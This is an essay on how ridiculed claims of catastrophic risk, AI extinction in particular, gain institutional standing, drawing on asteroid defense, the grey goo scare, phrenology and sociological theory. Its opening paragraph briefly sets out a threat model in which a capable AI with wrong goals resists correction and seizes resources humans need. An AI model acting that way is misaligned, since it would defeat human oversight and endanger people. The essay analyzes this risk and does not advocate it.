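# How Claims of Catastrophic AI Risk Gain Institutional Credibility: Lessons from Asteroid Defense, SETI and Climate Science

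## What it takes for a ridiculed claim to be taken seriously

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans. The usual argument is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at planning, research and persuasion, that nobody yet has a dependable way to give such systems the goals their developers intend, and that a very capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction and take over resources humans need to live. For decades the idea circulated among a few researchers and in science fiction, and a politician who raised it risked looking foolish. Officials and scientists call this problem the "giggle factor", meaning that jokes about a subject make it risky to support. By September 2026, Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), US senators as far apart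 as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders were treating the danger as real.

A claim of this kind can be false, fail to persuade the specialists in its field, or lack institutional credibility, which a claim has when governments, scientific bodies or large organizations commit money or staff to it or make rules based on it. People arguing about AI often confuse these failings, although a claim can easily have one without another. George Combe, the leading advocate of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, wrongly held that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's character. The city's anatomists told him he was wrong, yet he lobbied successfully for prison programs that would train inmates for work suited to their innate capacities, as Gieryn (1983) recounts in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. By contrast, the physicist John Tyndall advised Britain's Board of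 Trade on lighthouse illumination from 1866 until he resigned in protest in 1882, but the Board followed its engineers instead.

The claim that AI will cause human extinction is unusually hard to check, because nobody can wait for the outcome and then record it. People are therefore tempted to judge the claim by its institutional standing. A Senate hearing, however, is evidence about extinction only to the extent that the senators, or the people who briefed them, examined the reasons for expecting it.

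### Five routes to standing

A legitimation route is a way for a claim to gain institutional credibility. Five such routes recur in the histories of asteroid defense, climate science and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

- Funding: the US National Science Foundation, in Gieryn's example, sets standards under which some physicists and no psychics receive grants.
- Surveys: AI researchers answer questionnaires about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and campaigners quote the results to legislators.
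- Formal assessments, in which an appointed expert panel judges the state of knowledge for decision-makers: the U.S. Congress, in its *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), ordered a study that covered self-replicating machines.
- Professional societies: the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let Combe form a phrenological section, and so kept his subject off its program.
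- Witnessed events, which let outsiders see a hazard without relying on expert argument: environmental organizations pointed to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl when they called for tighter regulation, as Kuran and Sunstein note in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999).

Any of these can backfire, either by lowering a claim's credibility or by producing policies that its advocates did not want.

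The word "survey" means different things in asteroid defense and AI risk. Astronomers who study asteroids use it for a systematic telescope search that catalogs objects approaching Earth. Once they know an object's orbit, they can calculate whether it will hit, so a search that finds no large object on a collision course is a reason to worry less. In the AI case, a survey is a questionnaire, which records opinions about the hazard rather than observations of it. A low average probability is reassuring only if the respondents have some sound basis for their numbers, which the questionnaire alone cannot establish.

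### What sociologists have found about standing

Legitimacy is a general perception that someone's actions are proper by a community's norms. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) divides organizational legitimacy into three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, and moral legitimacy rests on its approval. Cognitive legitimacy depends on whether the audience can make sense of the organization or, better still, takes it for granted.

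Suchman wrote about organizations, but the distinctions apply fairly easily to claims. Lichtenberg cites polls from 2026 in which 71% or more of Americans opposed a data center in their area. A politician who answers to those voters benefits from a warning about AI whatever he thinks of extinction, and this gives the warning pragmatic legitimacy. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing challenges the moral legitimacy of such warnings. The giggle factor seems to be mostly a lack of cognitive legitimacy, because listeners know the story from films and associate it with them. Suchman also treats gaining, maintaining and repairing legitimacy as separate tasks, which is useful for a case like SETI, whose government funding Congress cancelled in 1993.

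Calling a subject unscientific is a common way to dismiss it. Philosophers have long looked for a property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that observations could refute a theory. Gieryn instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice. He used the term boundary-work for the way they credit science with selected characteristics to mark off another activity as non-science. They select different characteristics for different rivals. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Victorian clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he distinguished it from the work of engineers, whose practical skill many Britons credited for steam engines and telegraphs. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, since science has all of these characteristics.

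Scientists use boundary-work to expand their authority, shut out rivals and protect their independence. Edinburgh's anatomists were shutting out a rival when they attacked phrenology for its religious ambitions and its vagueness. The phrenologist Combe held that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, but the philosopher William Hamilton measured it and found the reverse. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science that relied on feeling the skull, so exact measurements were irrelevant. When Hamilton challenged him to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology, Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and he compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of Logic, and the School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists.

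Anyone whom specialists reject can invoke Galileo, so the comparison doesn't help distinguish a neglected truth from an error. Hamilton took the more useful approach of finding a prediction that measurements could contradict, then watching how its author responded when they did.

Boundary-work also happens in formal assessments. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics meeting in San Diego because Soviet scientists were attending. A month later a National Academy of Sciences panel reported on whether open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military. It recommended no restrictions on the great bulk of university research, arguing that this research is basic and had contributed very little to the leaks. In the same report, the panel stressed that military and industrial technology owes much to basic research, and hinted that the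 government should fund more of it. The panel may well have been right on both counts, but Gieryn's point is that it separated basic from applied work when that protected scientists, and played down the distinction when it would have cost them money. Expert panels, including those on AI, have professional interests.

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) is about how a group of researchers moves from the margin to the center. It defines such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals, and it offers four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field are unhappy with its main tendencies. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get grants, jobs and prestige, and when they can meet potential recruits repeatedly in places such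 as laboratories, conferences and research retreats. Success also depends on how well members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field.

These are loose generalizations from case studies. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on a social science blog, objects that Frickel and Gross list favorable conditions but say little about the concrete mechanisms that link those conditions to an outcome. Still, at least some people in the AI risk field were reading about the theory well before their own movement had much success. In July 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published an interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Frickel said that having good ideas is necessary but not sufficient, and that winning ideas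 are "ideas whose champions strategically organize support for their projects".

A skeptic could fairly conclude from this that the later success of the AI extinction claim proves little, because its advocates organized well. The same reasoning applies equally to the claim's opponents. Frickel's own example was climate change, where he thought the scientists had the data but the deniers had organized first.

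Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, explain how a belief about a risk can spread through a whole society. People judge an event likely when examples of it come easily to mind, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. When a striking event leads some people to voice alarm, others who know little about the matter take that alarm as information and adopt the belief (an informational cascade). Still others repeat the belief, or keep their doubts to themselves, to win approval (a reputational cascade). Every repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind and therefore seem more likely, so more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and the people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs. These people work in government, business, the media and nonprofits, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or mixed.

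A cascade breaks the link between how widely people hold a belief and how much evidence there is for it, even when each person acts sensibly. People with no information of their own often do well to follow others who seem to have some. The claim that spreads may also be true. Kuran and Sunstein think that campaigns of this sort often do good by forcing debate on neglected problems, and that they sometimes do great harm. Lichtenberg applies the idea to the resignation post that set off the September 2026 debate. That post drew more than 100 million views, while a nearly identical one in May 2024 drew 6.1 million.

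The same mechanism can suppress a claim. An official who privately thinks that asteroid impacts deserve a budget, but expects his colleagues to laugh at the idea, has a reason to laugh along. When he does, the next official has more reason to think the subject is a joke. On this reading, the giggle factor is a reputational cascade, and it can collapse quickly once a few respected people stop laughing. A legislature's tone may therefore change suddenly because of new evidence, or only because members have realized that it is now safe to speak.

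### What three precedents can show

Asteroid impacts, SETI and climate change come to mind as precedents for AI partly because each gained standing, which seriously limits what they can show. Estimating how often ridiculed claims gain acceptance would require counting all those that people have pressed on institutions, and most of them left little trace. *Movement Emergence and Success*, a study of how communities mobilize, describes the same problem in research on social movements, where scholars who look only at the movements that took off exaggerate how common movements are and misread what produces them. It proposes comparing whole populations in which a movement could have arisen, but nobody has compiled such a population of ridiculed warnings. The three precedents therefore cannot show that the AI extinction claim was likely to gain acceptance, still less that it deserves it.

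Historical cases can support more modest conclusions. One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, so a single government asteroid program disproves the idea that a laughable subject can never win public money. SETI lost its funding despite being scientifically respectable, which shows that respectability doesn't secure funding. Detailed histories also show the order of events, such as whether money arrived before or after a witnessed event, and that order limits what could have caused what.

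SETI is a research program that searches for signals from other civilizations. Unlike advocates in the other two cases, its supporters were not asking anyone to guard against a danger. We can learn from its history how scientists and politicians handle an embarrassing subject, but little about how they weigh a small or disputed probability of disaster against the cost of preventing it, which is the harder part of the AI question.

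### A warning that lost its standing

The fear of "grey goo" is a useful contrast, and in one respect it is closer to the AI case than asteroids are, because a technologist warned that his own field might kill everyone. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, an early promoter of nanotechnology, raised the possibility that engineers could build microscopic machines that copy themselves, and that the machines could escape. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes the result as a plague of nanorobots that spreads across the biosphere, consumes its resources and wipes out humans and all other life.

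Official attention came in 2003. Remarks by the Prince of Wales that year produced banner headlines about grey goo, as a member of the British working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World. On December 3 the nanotechnology act became law in the United States. In it Congress ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the need for standards or strategies for responsible development, and named self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into natural environments among the topics. The Council set up a review committee in response, as the National Research Council's *Statement of Task* records. (The act also listed, among the societal concerns that officials had to consider, the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".)

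The claim gained a little institutional credibility, as measured by money, staff and rules. Congress asked for a one-time study of the danger, and in the same act authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies to advance the technology.

Specialists were already turning away from the warning about self-replicating nanorobots. In November 2003 a report appeared on a workshop held by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought such robots were probably physically impossible, while some worried about the health effects of nanotubes and other nanoparticles. In June 2004 Drexler, who had issued the warning, revised it in a paper with Chris Phoenix, which argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and is simpler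 and more efficient without them. The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the fear had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues. The two academies' full report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), appeared that July and presented nanoparticles as the issue needing immediate research.

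Several things hurt the credibility of the grey goo claim, and they cannot be ranked from a single case. Experts doubted the physics, there was no accident for outsiders to observe, and safety work shifted to a nearer hazard that laboratories could study. Drexler's revision probably mattered a good deal, since the claim lost its most prominent advocate. He still held that runaway replicators are possible in theory, but argued that manufacturers had no reason to build anything like them because a safer design would work better. AI developers have no agreed counterpart to that design, and they have strong commercial reasons to build systems that act with less and less human direction.

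## How the asteroid threat became a government program

Like grey goo, asteroid impacts sounded like science fiction when Congress first asked for a study of them, but the asteroid claim kept its credibility. Since 1998, NASA has run a formal search for large objects that could hit Earth. Much of what we know about the early politics comes from *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by the planetary scientist Clark Chapman. He helped bring the subject to Congress, so he is hardly neutral, but he had no funding to study the hazard and is often blunt about his colleagues' mistakes.

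### From the dinosaurs to a House committee

Astronomers had the basic facts long before anyone acted on them. In 1932 they found the first asteroid whose orbit crosses Earth's, and in 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard described what would happen if one a few miles wide hit Earth. In the late 1960s a class of MIT engineering students worked out how to stop the asteroid Icarus if it were on a collision course, but Chapman writes that their study "led nowhere".

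In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* about a thin layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy. The layer was rich in iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. They argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had struck 66 million years ago and caused the mass extinction that ended the dinosaurs. The paper gave people a specific example of what an impact can do to life. The NASA scientist David Morrison, who later led the first official study of the impact hazard, dates most scientific and public interest in it from the Alvarez paper (Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*).

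That same summer a panel of NASA's outside advisers, meeting on Martha's Vineyard, suggested that the agency look into the danger from asteroids and comets. Chapman found no sign that the Alvarez work had prompted them. Their suggestion led to a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, where the geologist Eugene Shoemaker chaired a group of astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts. They estimated the risk, discussed telescopes for finding dangerous objects, and considered using nuclear explosives against them. Members then wrote a 90-page draft report, which NASA never released.

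The report, the first formal assessment of the hazard, went unreleased for most of a decade. Some people suspected that NASA had buried it because of its nuclear proposals. One member, George Wetherill, had in fact worried that talk of bombs in space could destabilize relations with the Soviet Union. Years later Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, the responsible NASA official and several members, and concluded that Shoemaker, the chairman, had simply taken on too much work and never finished the report.

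Scientists who accepted that impacts happen could still find the modern hazard embarrassing. In 1988 Chapman and Morrison submitted an abstract about it to a conference on mass extinctions. The organizers rejected it, partly because they feared that raising a present-day threat would distort what they hoped would be a rational discussion of the past. After an appeal they allowed a poster, but no talk. This looks like the boundary-work that Gieryn described, except that the organizers did not dispute the underlying science. Many paleontologists still doubted that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and the organizers apparently didn't want to defend that claim and a doomsday warning together.

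In 1989 Chapman and Morrison published a popular book, *Cosmic Catastrophes*, whose last chapter described the Snowmass workshop. A small asteroid passed near Earth that year, and an exaggerated NASA press release about it made headlines around the world. On June 26 of that year, Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members, including Terry Dawson, who worked for Representative George Brown and kept the subject alive in the House until 1995. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the main professional society of aerospace engineers, then wrote a white paper calling for more effort to find threatening objects, and lobbied for it. In September 1990, at Brown's request, Dawson added language to NASA's authorization bill. The language said that the chance of a large impact was "extremely small" but that it was "only prudent" to prepare because the consequences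 were so large. It directed NASA to run two studies, one to design a much faster search and one to examine ways to deflect or destroy an asteroid.

Chapman dates the first technical article on the hazard in a peer-reviewed journal to 1992, two years after the House committee acted. He and Morrison sent their own analysis to Science, which declined even to have it reviewed, and Nature published it in 1994. The committee relied on a briefing, a popular book and the word of an engineering society whose members stood to gain from any program that followed. The claim happened to be sound, but the committee would have accepted an unsound one almost as readily on the same kind of support.

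Morrison chaired the first study, and its report appeared in 1992 as NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*. The name comes from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, which probably did not help the proposal's credibility. The report proposed six telescopes with mirrors 2.5 meters across, spread over both hemispheres. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and within about 25 years they would find more than 90% of the threatening asteroids larger than 1 kilometer. Electronic cameras and computers had only recently made this practical. Morrison told *Time* in early 1993 that the project would have been "completely impossible" ten or fifteen years before, when it would have had to use photographic plates.

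### The arithmetic of a rare disaster

Nobody in recorded history had seen an asteroid destroy a city, so the astronomers needed some way to compare impacts with floods and earthquakes. They multiplied how often an impact happens by how many people it would kill. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Steven Ostro give a simple version in Sagan and Ostro's *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They assumed that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people, mostly through starvation and disease:

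expected deaths per year = (1 ÷ 500,000) × 1,500,000,000 = 3,000

About 5.6 billion people were alive in 1994, so each had roughly a one in two million chance of dying this way in a given year, or about 1 in 27,000 over a seventy-year life. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1998, Chapman presented a table that put an American's lifetime risk at 1 in 20,000, the same as for a passenger aircraft crash and higher than for a flood (1 in 30,000) or a tornado (1 in 60,000) (Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*). The inputs to these estimates are rough. In his own history, Chapman refers to hundreds of deaths a year worldwide, and Sagan and Ostro called their death toll highly uncertain.

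Most of the expected deaths come from the rarest impacts. Asteroids 200 meters wide hit far more often than those 2 kilometers wide, but each devastates only one region, and the rest of the world can send help. Above a threshold somewhere between 1 and 2 kilometers, an impact would throw up enough dust to dim the sun and ruin harvests worldwide. Morrison calculated that all the impacts below this threshold together pose between a hundredth and a tenth of the hazard from those above it. This is why the 1992 plan targeted objects 1 kilometer and larger.

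Although asteroid impacts are estimated to kill an average of 3,000 people a year, the actual number in nearly every year is zero. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, told a conference in 1995 that mathematicians find it easy to multiply the probability of an impact by the deaths it would cause and treat the result like any other trouble. Politicians, he said, look carefully at what happens during their terms of office. An article in Times Higher Education objected that even if asteroids and nuclear accidents pose the same risk to an individual, that does not determine how much effort to devote to either.

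Sagan and Ostro saw that the average could mislead in both directions. Smoking killed about 3 million people a year, a thousand times the asteroid figure, so a health minister might reasonably ignore asteroids. If the end of civilization is a different kind of loss from the same number of separate deaths, they argued, then pandemics and runaway global warming have the same claim on our attention, and nobody had shown that asteroids were the most likely disaster of that kind. The choice of comparisons can also become political. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* describes a dispute over a later asteroid report, which removed climate change from its table of yearly deaths partly because the climate debate might distract from the subject. One critic, Mark Boslough, called it inappropriate to remove data to avoid controversy.

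Although flawed, the calculation rested on measurements. Geologists had dated Moon rocks from the Apollo missions and counted craters on surfaces of known age, which gave a rate of impacts for the Earth and Moon together. Astronomers had separately used telescopes to estimate how many asteroids cross Earth's orbit. An official who distrusted astronomers could therefore find out where the figure of 500,000 years came from. Nobody has a comparable record from which to calculate the frequency of extinctions caused by AI.

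### How a search lowers the risk without finding anything

In the same testimony, Chapman told the House subcommittee that at least 2,000 asteroids larger than a kilometer could strike Earth. Astronomers had charted about 245 of them, none on course to hit in the foreseeable future. If they charted 1,800 and certified them all as safe, he said, the risk would be ten times lower.

Searching for asteroids lowers the estimated risk without moving any of them. An asteroid's orbit is predictable, so any given one either will hit us in the next century or won't, and the statistical risk reflects our ignorance of which, if any, will. Suppose we divide the 3,000 expected deaths a year equally among 2,000 uncharted asteroids, or 1.5 for each. Once astronomers have shown that 1,800 of them will miss, the remaining 200 account for 300 expected deaths a year. If astronomers instead found that one of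 the 1,800 was on a collision course, the estimate would rise sharply, but governments would probably have decades to push the asteroid aside or prepare.

An asteroid survey can't remove all of the impact risk, because comets from the outer solar system may appear only months before they arrive. In 1992 astronomers thought comets made up a sizable part of the danger, so the Spaceguard report said a survey would find 90% of the large asteroids but cut the total risk by at most 75%. By 2005 Morrison attributed at least 99% of the risk in the most important size range to asteroids. Astronomers also have to estimate how many asteroids they haven't found. They do this by tracking how many of a telescope's detections are already in the catalog, a share that rises from almost none early in a search to most of them later on. Using this method, they lowered their estimate of the number of large asteroids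 near Earth from 2,000 to about 1,100.

The search has had its clearest success with the most dangerous asteroids. By 2005 astronomers had found essentially all the nearby asteroids around 5 kilometers wide, which may be roughly large enough to cause a mass extinction, and none of them will hit Earth within the next century. Morrison wrote that humanity is not about to die out as the dinosaurs did, unless a large comet hits.

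### The bomb designers arrive

NASA's second study, on how to stop an asteroid, did considerable harm to the cause of asteroid defense. John Rather of NASA headquarters held the study's workshop in January 1992 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and invited many former colleagues from the weapons laboratories. Several participants had worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, the American program to shoot down nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had dissolved a few weeks earlier, and the program's future was in doubt.

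Morrison (2003) recalled the meeting in a memoir he wrote after Teller's death. The meeting opened with a paper in which Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, claimed that any asteroid more than 4 meters wide would get through the atmosphere and explode on the ground. Wood estimated that this happened about once a year and killed hundreds of people a year on average. But the atmosphere breaks up such small objects harmlessly, and people would have noticed hundreds of deaths a year. Morrison and Shoemaker explained this in the first session, and nobody asked them a question. The weapons scientists then gave talk after talk about shooting down 4-meter asteroids at the last moment, with interceptors waiting on the launch pad. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that 4 meters is about the size of an intercontinental missile.

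Teller suggested that it might be appropriate to develop a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built, for use against the largest asteroids. In an after-dinner speech, he proposed practicing on asteroids that passed closer to Earth than the Moon, so that people would know what to do when a real threat came.

The organizers had kept the press out, which made reporters more curious. The San Jose Mercury News investigated, and the physicist Robert Park wrote a skeptical article for the New York Times. A Wall Street Journal headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Commentators asked whether the bomb designers were looking for work now that the Cold War was over, and whether the astronomers mainly wanted telescopes. Chapman asked the organizers to leave his name off the workshop's report.

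NASA kept its distance from both studies. It gave Congress short, watered-down summaries in spring 1993, printed few copies and issued no press release. In 1992 it had announced about $1.5 million for asteroid searches, but the following year it awarded less than $500,000. Chapman blames this at least partly on the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. Another reason was that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge of exploring the solar system, thought work on the hazard competed with the basic research he preferred to fund. He might well have given the search little money even without Teller's involvement.

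The public had less fixed views. In early 1993, Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, reported that only a quarter of Americans in his poll had heard of the impact hazard. Respondents were fairly willing to believe what scientists told them about it, but they were wary of plans to act on it, especially military ones. This suggests that the astronomers' claim might have been better received if it had not come with proposals to use bombs.

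### The deflection dilemma

Sagan thought the ability to deflect asteroids was more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. If a country can push an asteroid away from Earth, it can also push a harmless one toward Earth. This problem became known as the deflection dilemma. Sagan, Ostro and their colleagues calculated that about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives could steer an asteroid called 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. Only about one of the large asteroids known at the time would offer such a chance in a century. With a complete catalog of 2,000, however, a government might need no more than a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it toward Earth.

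Sagan and Ostro put the natural chance of a civilization-threatening impact at one in a few thousand per century. They did not know the chance that some future Hitler would misuse the technology, but they thought it was probably much higher. A search would also give decades of warning before a real impact, so governments would lose almost nothing by waiting to build defenses until they had found a threatening object. Sagan and Ostro therefore supported the search and opposed building the defenses in advance. They acknowledged that other countries might detect deliberate misuse, because it would take a series of explosions. But they doubted that anyone would pay to monitor explosions so far from Earth, and they thought the asteroid might hide them from view. Founders Pledge's later reply, *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, presents the danger as much less worrying.

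The argument for waiting is strongest for large asteroids, which a search can find decades ahead, and weaker for comets, which may be found only a few months before impact. Teller also had a political objection to waiting. He said governments would find it extremely hard to agree on using nuclear devices in space, so they should start practicing how to reach agreement before an emergency.

Teller lost this argument among the people who knew the subject. The organizers of a conference in Erice, Sicily, in spring 1993 invited reporters and critics of Star Wars, and nearly everyone there wanted a statement against testing. Teller refused to sign one, so the compromise said that "many of us" believed testing could wait. By Morrison's account, "many" meant nearly everyone present except Teller. The astronomers had already changed his mind on other points. He dropped the claim about small asteroids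 within months of Los Alamos, and by January 1993 he seemed to accept a ground-based search. Morrison recalled in Skeptic that Sagan, Teller's old adversary, agreed with him by then that the hazard was real and that a search should come first.

Felicity Mellor, a scholar of science communication, reads this history more harshly. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), she argues that asteroid research helped to legitimize war in space. The astronomers described a threat from the sky and a rescue by technology. In her view, that kind of story already implied weapons as the solution, which drew the astronomers toward the people who built them. The astronomers remember resisting. They corrected Wood's errors, opposed Teller's experiments and pushed for telescopes.

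Both accounts can be true, because someone who opposes a particular bomb may still supply the best excuse for it. Chapman cites a New York Times report that Chinese officials resisted a ban on nuclear tests in 1996, arguing that the weapons might be useful against asteroids. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* recounts that the Air Force published two studies in the 1990s that treated impacts as a matter of national security, the first of which coined the term "planetary defense". But the military got very little money for weapons as a result. Morrison wrote in 2005 that governments had spent essentially nothing on deflection technology. The most useful military contribution was a pair of Air Force telescopes in New Mexico, which became the most productive asteroid finders in the world. If Mellor is right, the main effect was on what people were willing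 to consider. That kind of legitimacy is hard to measure, both here and in the security framing of AI.

### A comet hits Jupiter, and the plan still stalls

In early 1993 Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a broken-up comet orbiting Jupiter. Its pieces struck the planet over about a week in July 1994, leaving black spots as large as Earth that anyone with a small backyard telescope could see. People followed the Hubble telescope's pictures on the World Wide Web, which was then new to most of them. Linda Billings, who later advised NASA on communicating about asteroids, watched from the lawn of the Naval Observatory in Washington. "We had solid evidence that impacts occur," she told Scientific American.

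The comet's collision with Jupiter changed astronomers' estimate of the risk very little. They already knew from craters that impacts occur, and Jupiter gets hit at least a thousand times more often than Earth. They did learn something about how a large impact affects an atmosphere. But Chapman thinks the collision made the public see the hazard as a distinct possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. Congress asked NASA for a new search plan before the last pieces of the comet had fallen.

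Shoemaker chaired this committee too and was again overcommitted, so the report came out nearly a year later, in June 1995. Its plan was cheaper than the 1992 one because detectors had improved. Two new 2-meter telescopes, working with smaller existing ones, could find 90% of the large asteroids within 15 years for about $60 million in total, or within 10 years if the Air Force and other countries helped. NASA sent the report to Congress in August but recommended against starting the search because its budget was under pressure. By then the comet was no longer in the news and Republicans had won control of the House. The parties didn't disagree much about asteroids, but Dawson, the staff member who had pushed the issue since 1989, was gone. Congress held no hearings on the report.

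Three years later, Chapman told the House subcommittee that "we are not conducting the Spaceguard Survey". An event that the whole world could watch had led to a committee and a report, but little else in four years. At the 1998 rate of discovery, astronomers would have needed nearly a century to find 90% of the large asteroids. NASA was spending less than $2 million a year on the search. Private donors were covering most of the cost of Spacewatch, a leading search telescope in Arizona, and the Planetary Society, a membership organization for space enthusiasts, had been paying individual asteroid hunters for more than a decade.

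### The false alarm of 1998

Congress returned to the subject because of a mistake. In December 1997 Jim Scotti used the Spacewatch telescope to discover 1997 XF11, an asteroid between 1 and 2 kilometers wide. Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid positions for astronomers worldwide. According to *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999), by February he had calculated that XF11 would pass Earth in October 2028 at roughly twice the distance of the Moon. In early March new observations from Texas lowered his best estimate of the distance to 46,000 kilometers.

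On March 11, without checking with any outside scientist, Marsden announced the close approach in a circular to astronomers. In a note for reporters, he wrote that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Within half an hour, the press officer of the American Astronomical Society had e-mailed the note to his list of science journalists. Marsden gave no probability, but his colleagues estimated one by drawing a circle around the predicted position to represent the stated uncertainty and comparing its area with Earth's. They got a chance of impact of at least 1 in 1,000.

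The true region of uncertainty was not close to circular, and Earth lay outside it. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California showed that the probability of an impact was effectively zero, using only observations made up to early February. The next day, journalists reported that newly found observations had removed the danger. Chapman calls this a myth, because the data needed to rule out an impact by XF11 had been on the Internet for two and a half months, and the few astronomers with any funding to study new asteroids had not yet analyzed them. He told the subcommittee that a search needed both telescopes and people to check orbits. He was probably right, although he had an interest in treating his field's mistake as a reason to fund it.

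This was the second scare Marsden had caused. In 1992 he had told reporters that Comet Swift-Tuttle had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth in 2126, and Yeomans had shown that it would miss. At the time, scientists were still arguing over whether the Los Alamos report should mention nuclear weapons. Gregory Canavan, who oversaw the report, told Time that the comet had ended the argument, even though it was a false alarm, because it "brought everyone's thinking into focus".

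XF11 had a similar effect on Congress. In May 1998, between the releases of two Hollywood films about impacts, a House subcommittee held a hearing at which members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the subject. NASA promised to find 90% of the asteroids larger than 1 kilometer within ten years, and in July it announced an office for the work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The scare was not the only cause, since the ten-year goal was already in NASA's strategic plan, though unfunded, and Carl Pilcher, the acting head of its solar system program, had arranged a meeting on improving the search before Marsden made his announcement. But the hearing seems to have turned a vague aim into a public commitment. NASA then spent about $3 million a year on the search, which had found about 60% of the large asteroids by 2004.

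The astronomers also lost some trust because of the error. The radio commentator Daniel Schorr asked, "Couldn't they have waited a few days before scaring us half to death?" An Associated Press reporter pursued an unfounded suspicion that Marsden had staged the affair to promote one of the films. The libertarian Mises Institute called the asteroid a "godsend" to a defense industry that had lost its enemy.

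In 1999 astronomers adopted a public rating for newly discovered objects, the Torino scale, named after the Italian city where they had met to discuss it. It developed from an index Richard Binzel of MIT had proposed before the scare. According to BBC Science Focus' *Asteroid alert*, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the destruction it would cause. It gave astronomers and reporters a common vocabulary, so nobody had to interpret a phrase like Marsden's.

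Putting a number on the risk did not prevent alarming headlines. In August 2003, after a week of observations, astronomers could not rule out that an asteroid called 2003 QQ47 would hit in 2014. Kaplinsky (2003) complained in *Near Earth, but far out* that one headline then read "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014". Sagan and Ostro had predicted in 1994 that a thorough search would reveal thousands of near misses before it found a real threat, and that the public might become more anxious than when it knew nothing. Morrison warned that such stories keep people interested but can backfire if the public decides that astronomers are incompetent or are crying wolf. A book chapter, *Planetary defence*, quotes the international lawyer James Green, who similarly argues that "asteroid paranoia" makes it easy to dismiss a real threat as a matter for science fiction fans.

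### Smaller asteroids and a bigger program

Once the search for large asteroids was well under way, the scientists turned to smaller ones. Morrison acknowledged in 2005 that a search for these would cost at least ten times as much and address a risk at least ten times smaller. Congress still told NASA that year to find 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger by 2020. An asteroid of that size could wreck a region but would not threaten humanity. The expected-deaths calculation, which had helped justify the first search, gave much weaker support for this one. By then the asteroid program had an office, a budget and supporters in Congress, and these probably influenced the decision more than the calculation did.

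They did not guarantee funding for the work. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it lacked the money to meet the 2020 goal, as Scientific American's *What 'Deep Impact' might an asteroid make on Earth, astronauts ask* reported. Four years after the deadline, astronomers had found less than half of the objects, according to *Outdoing the dinosaurs* (2024). Other governments did less. In 1999 Britain's science minister announced a task force on the asteroid threat. Goddard's *Collision course to extinction* (1999) welcomed the announcement as a rare case of a government acting on a long-term risk. The task force made 14 recommendations, but by Morrison's count in 2005, Britain had fully carried out only one, a center for educating the public.

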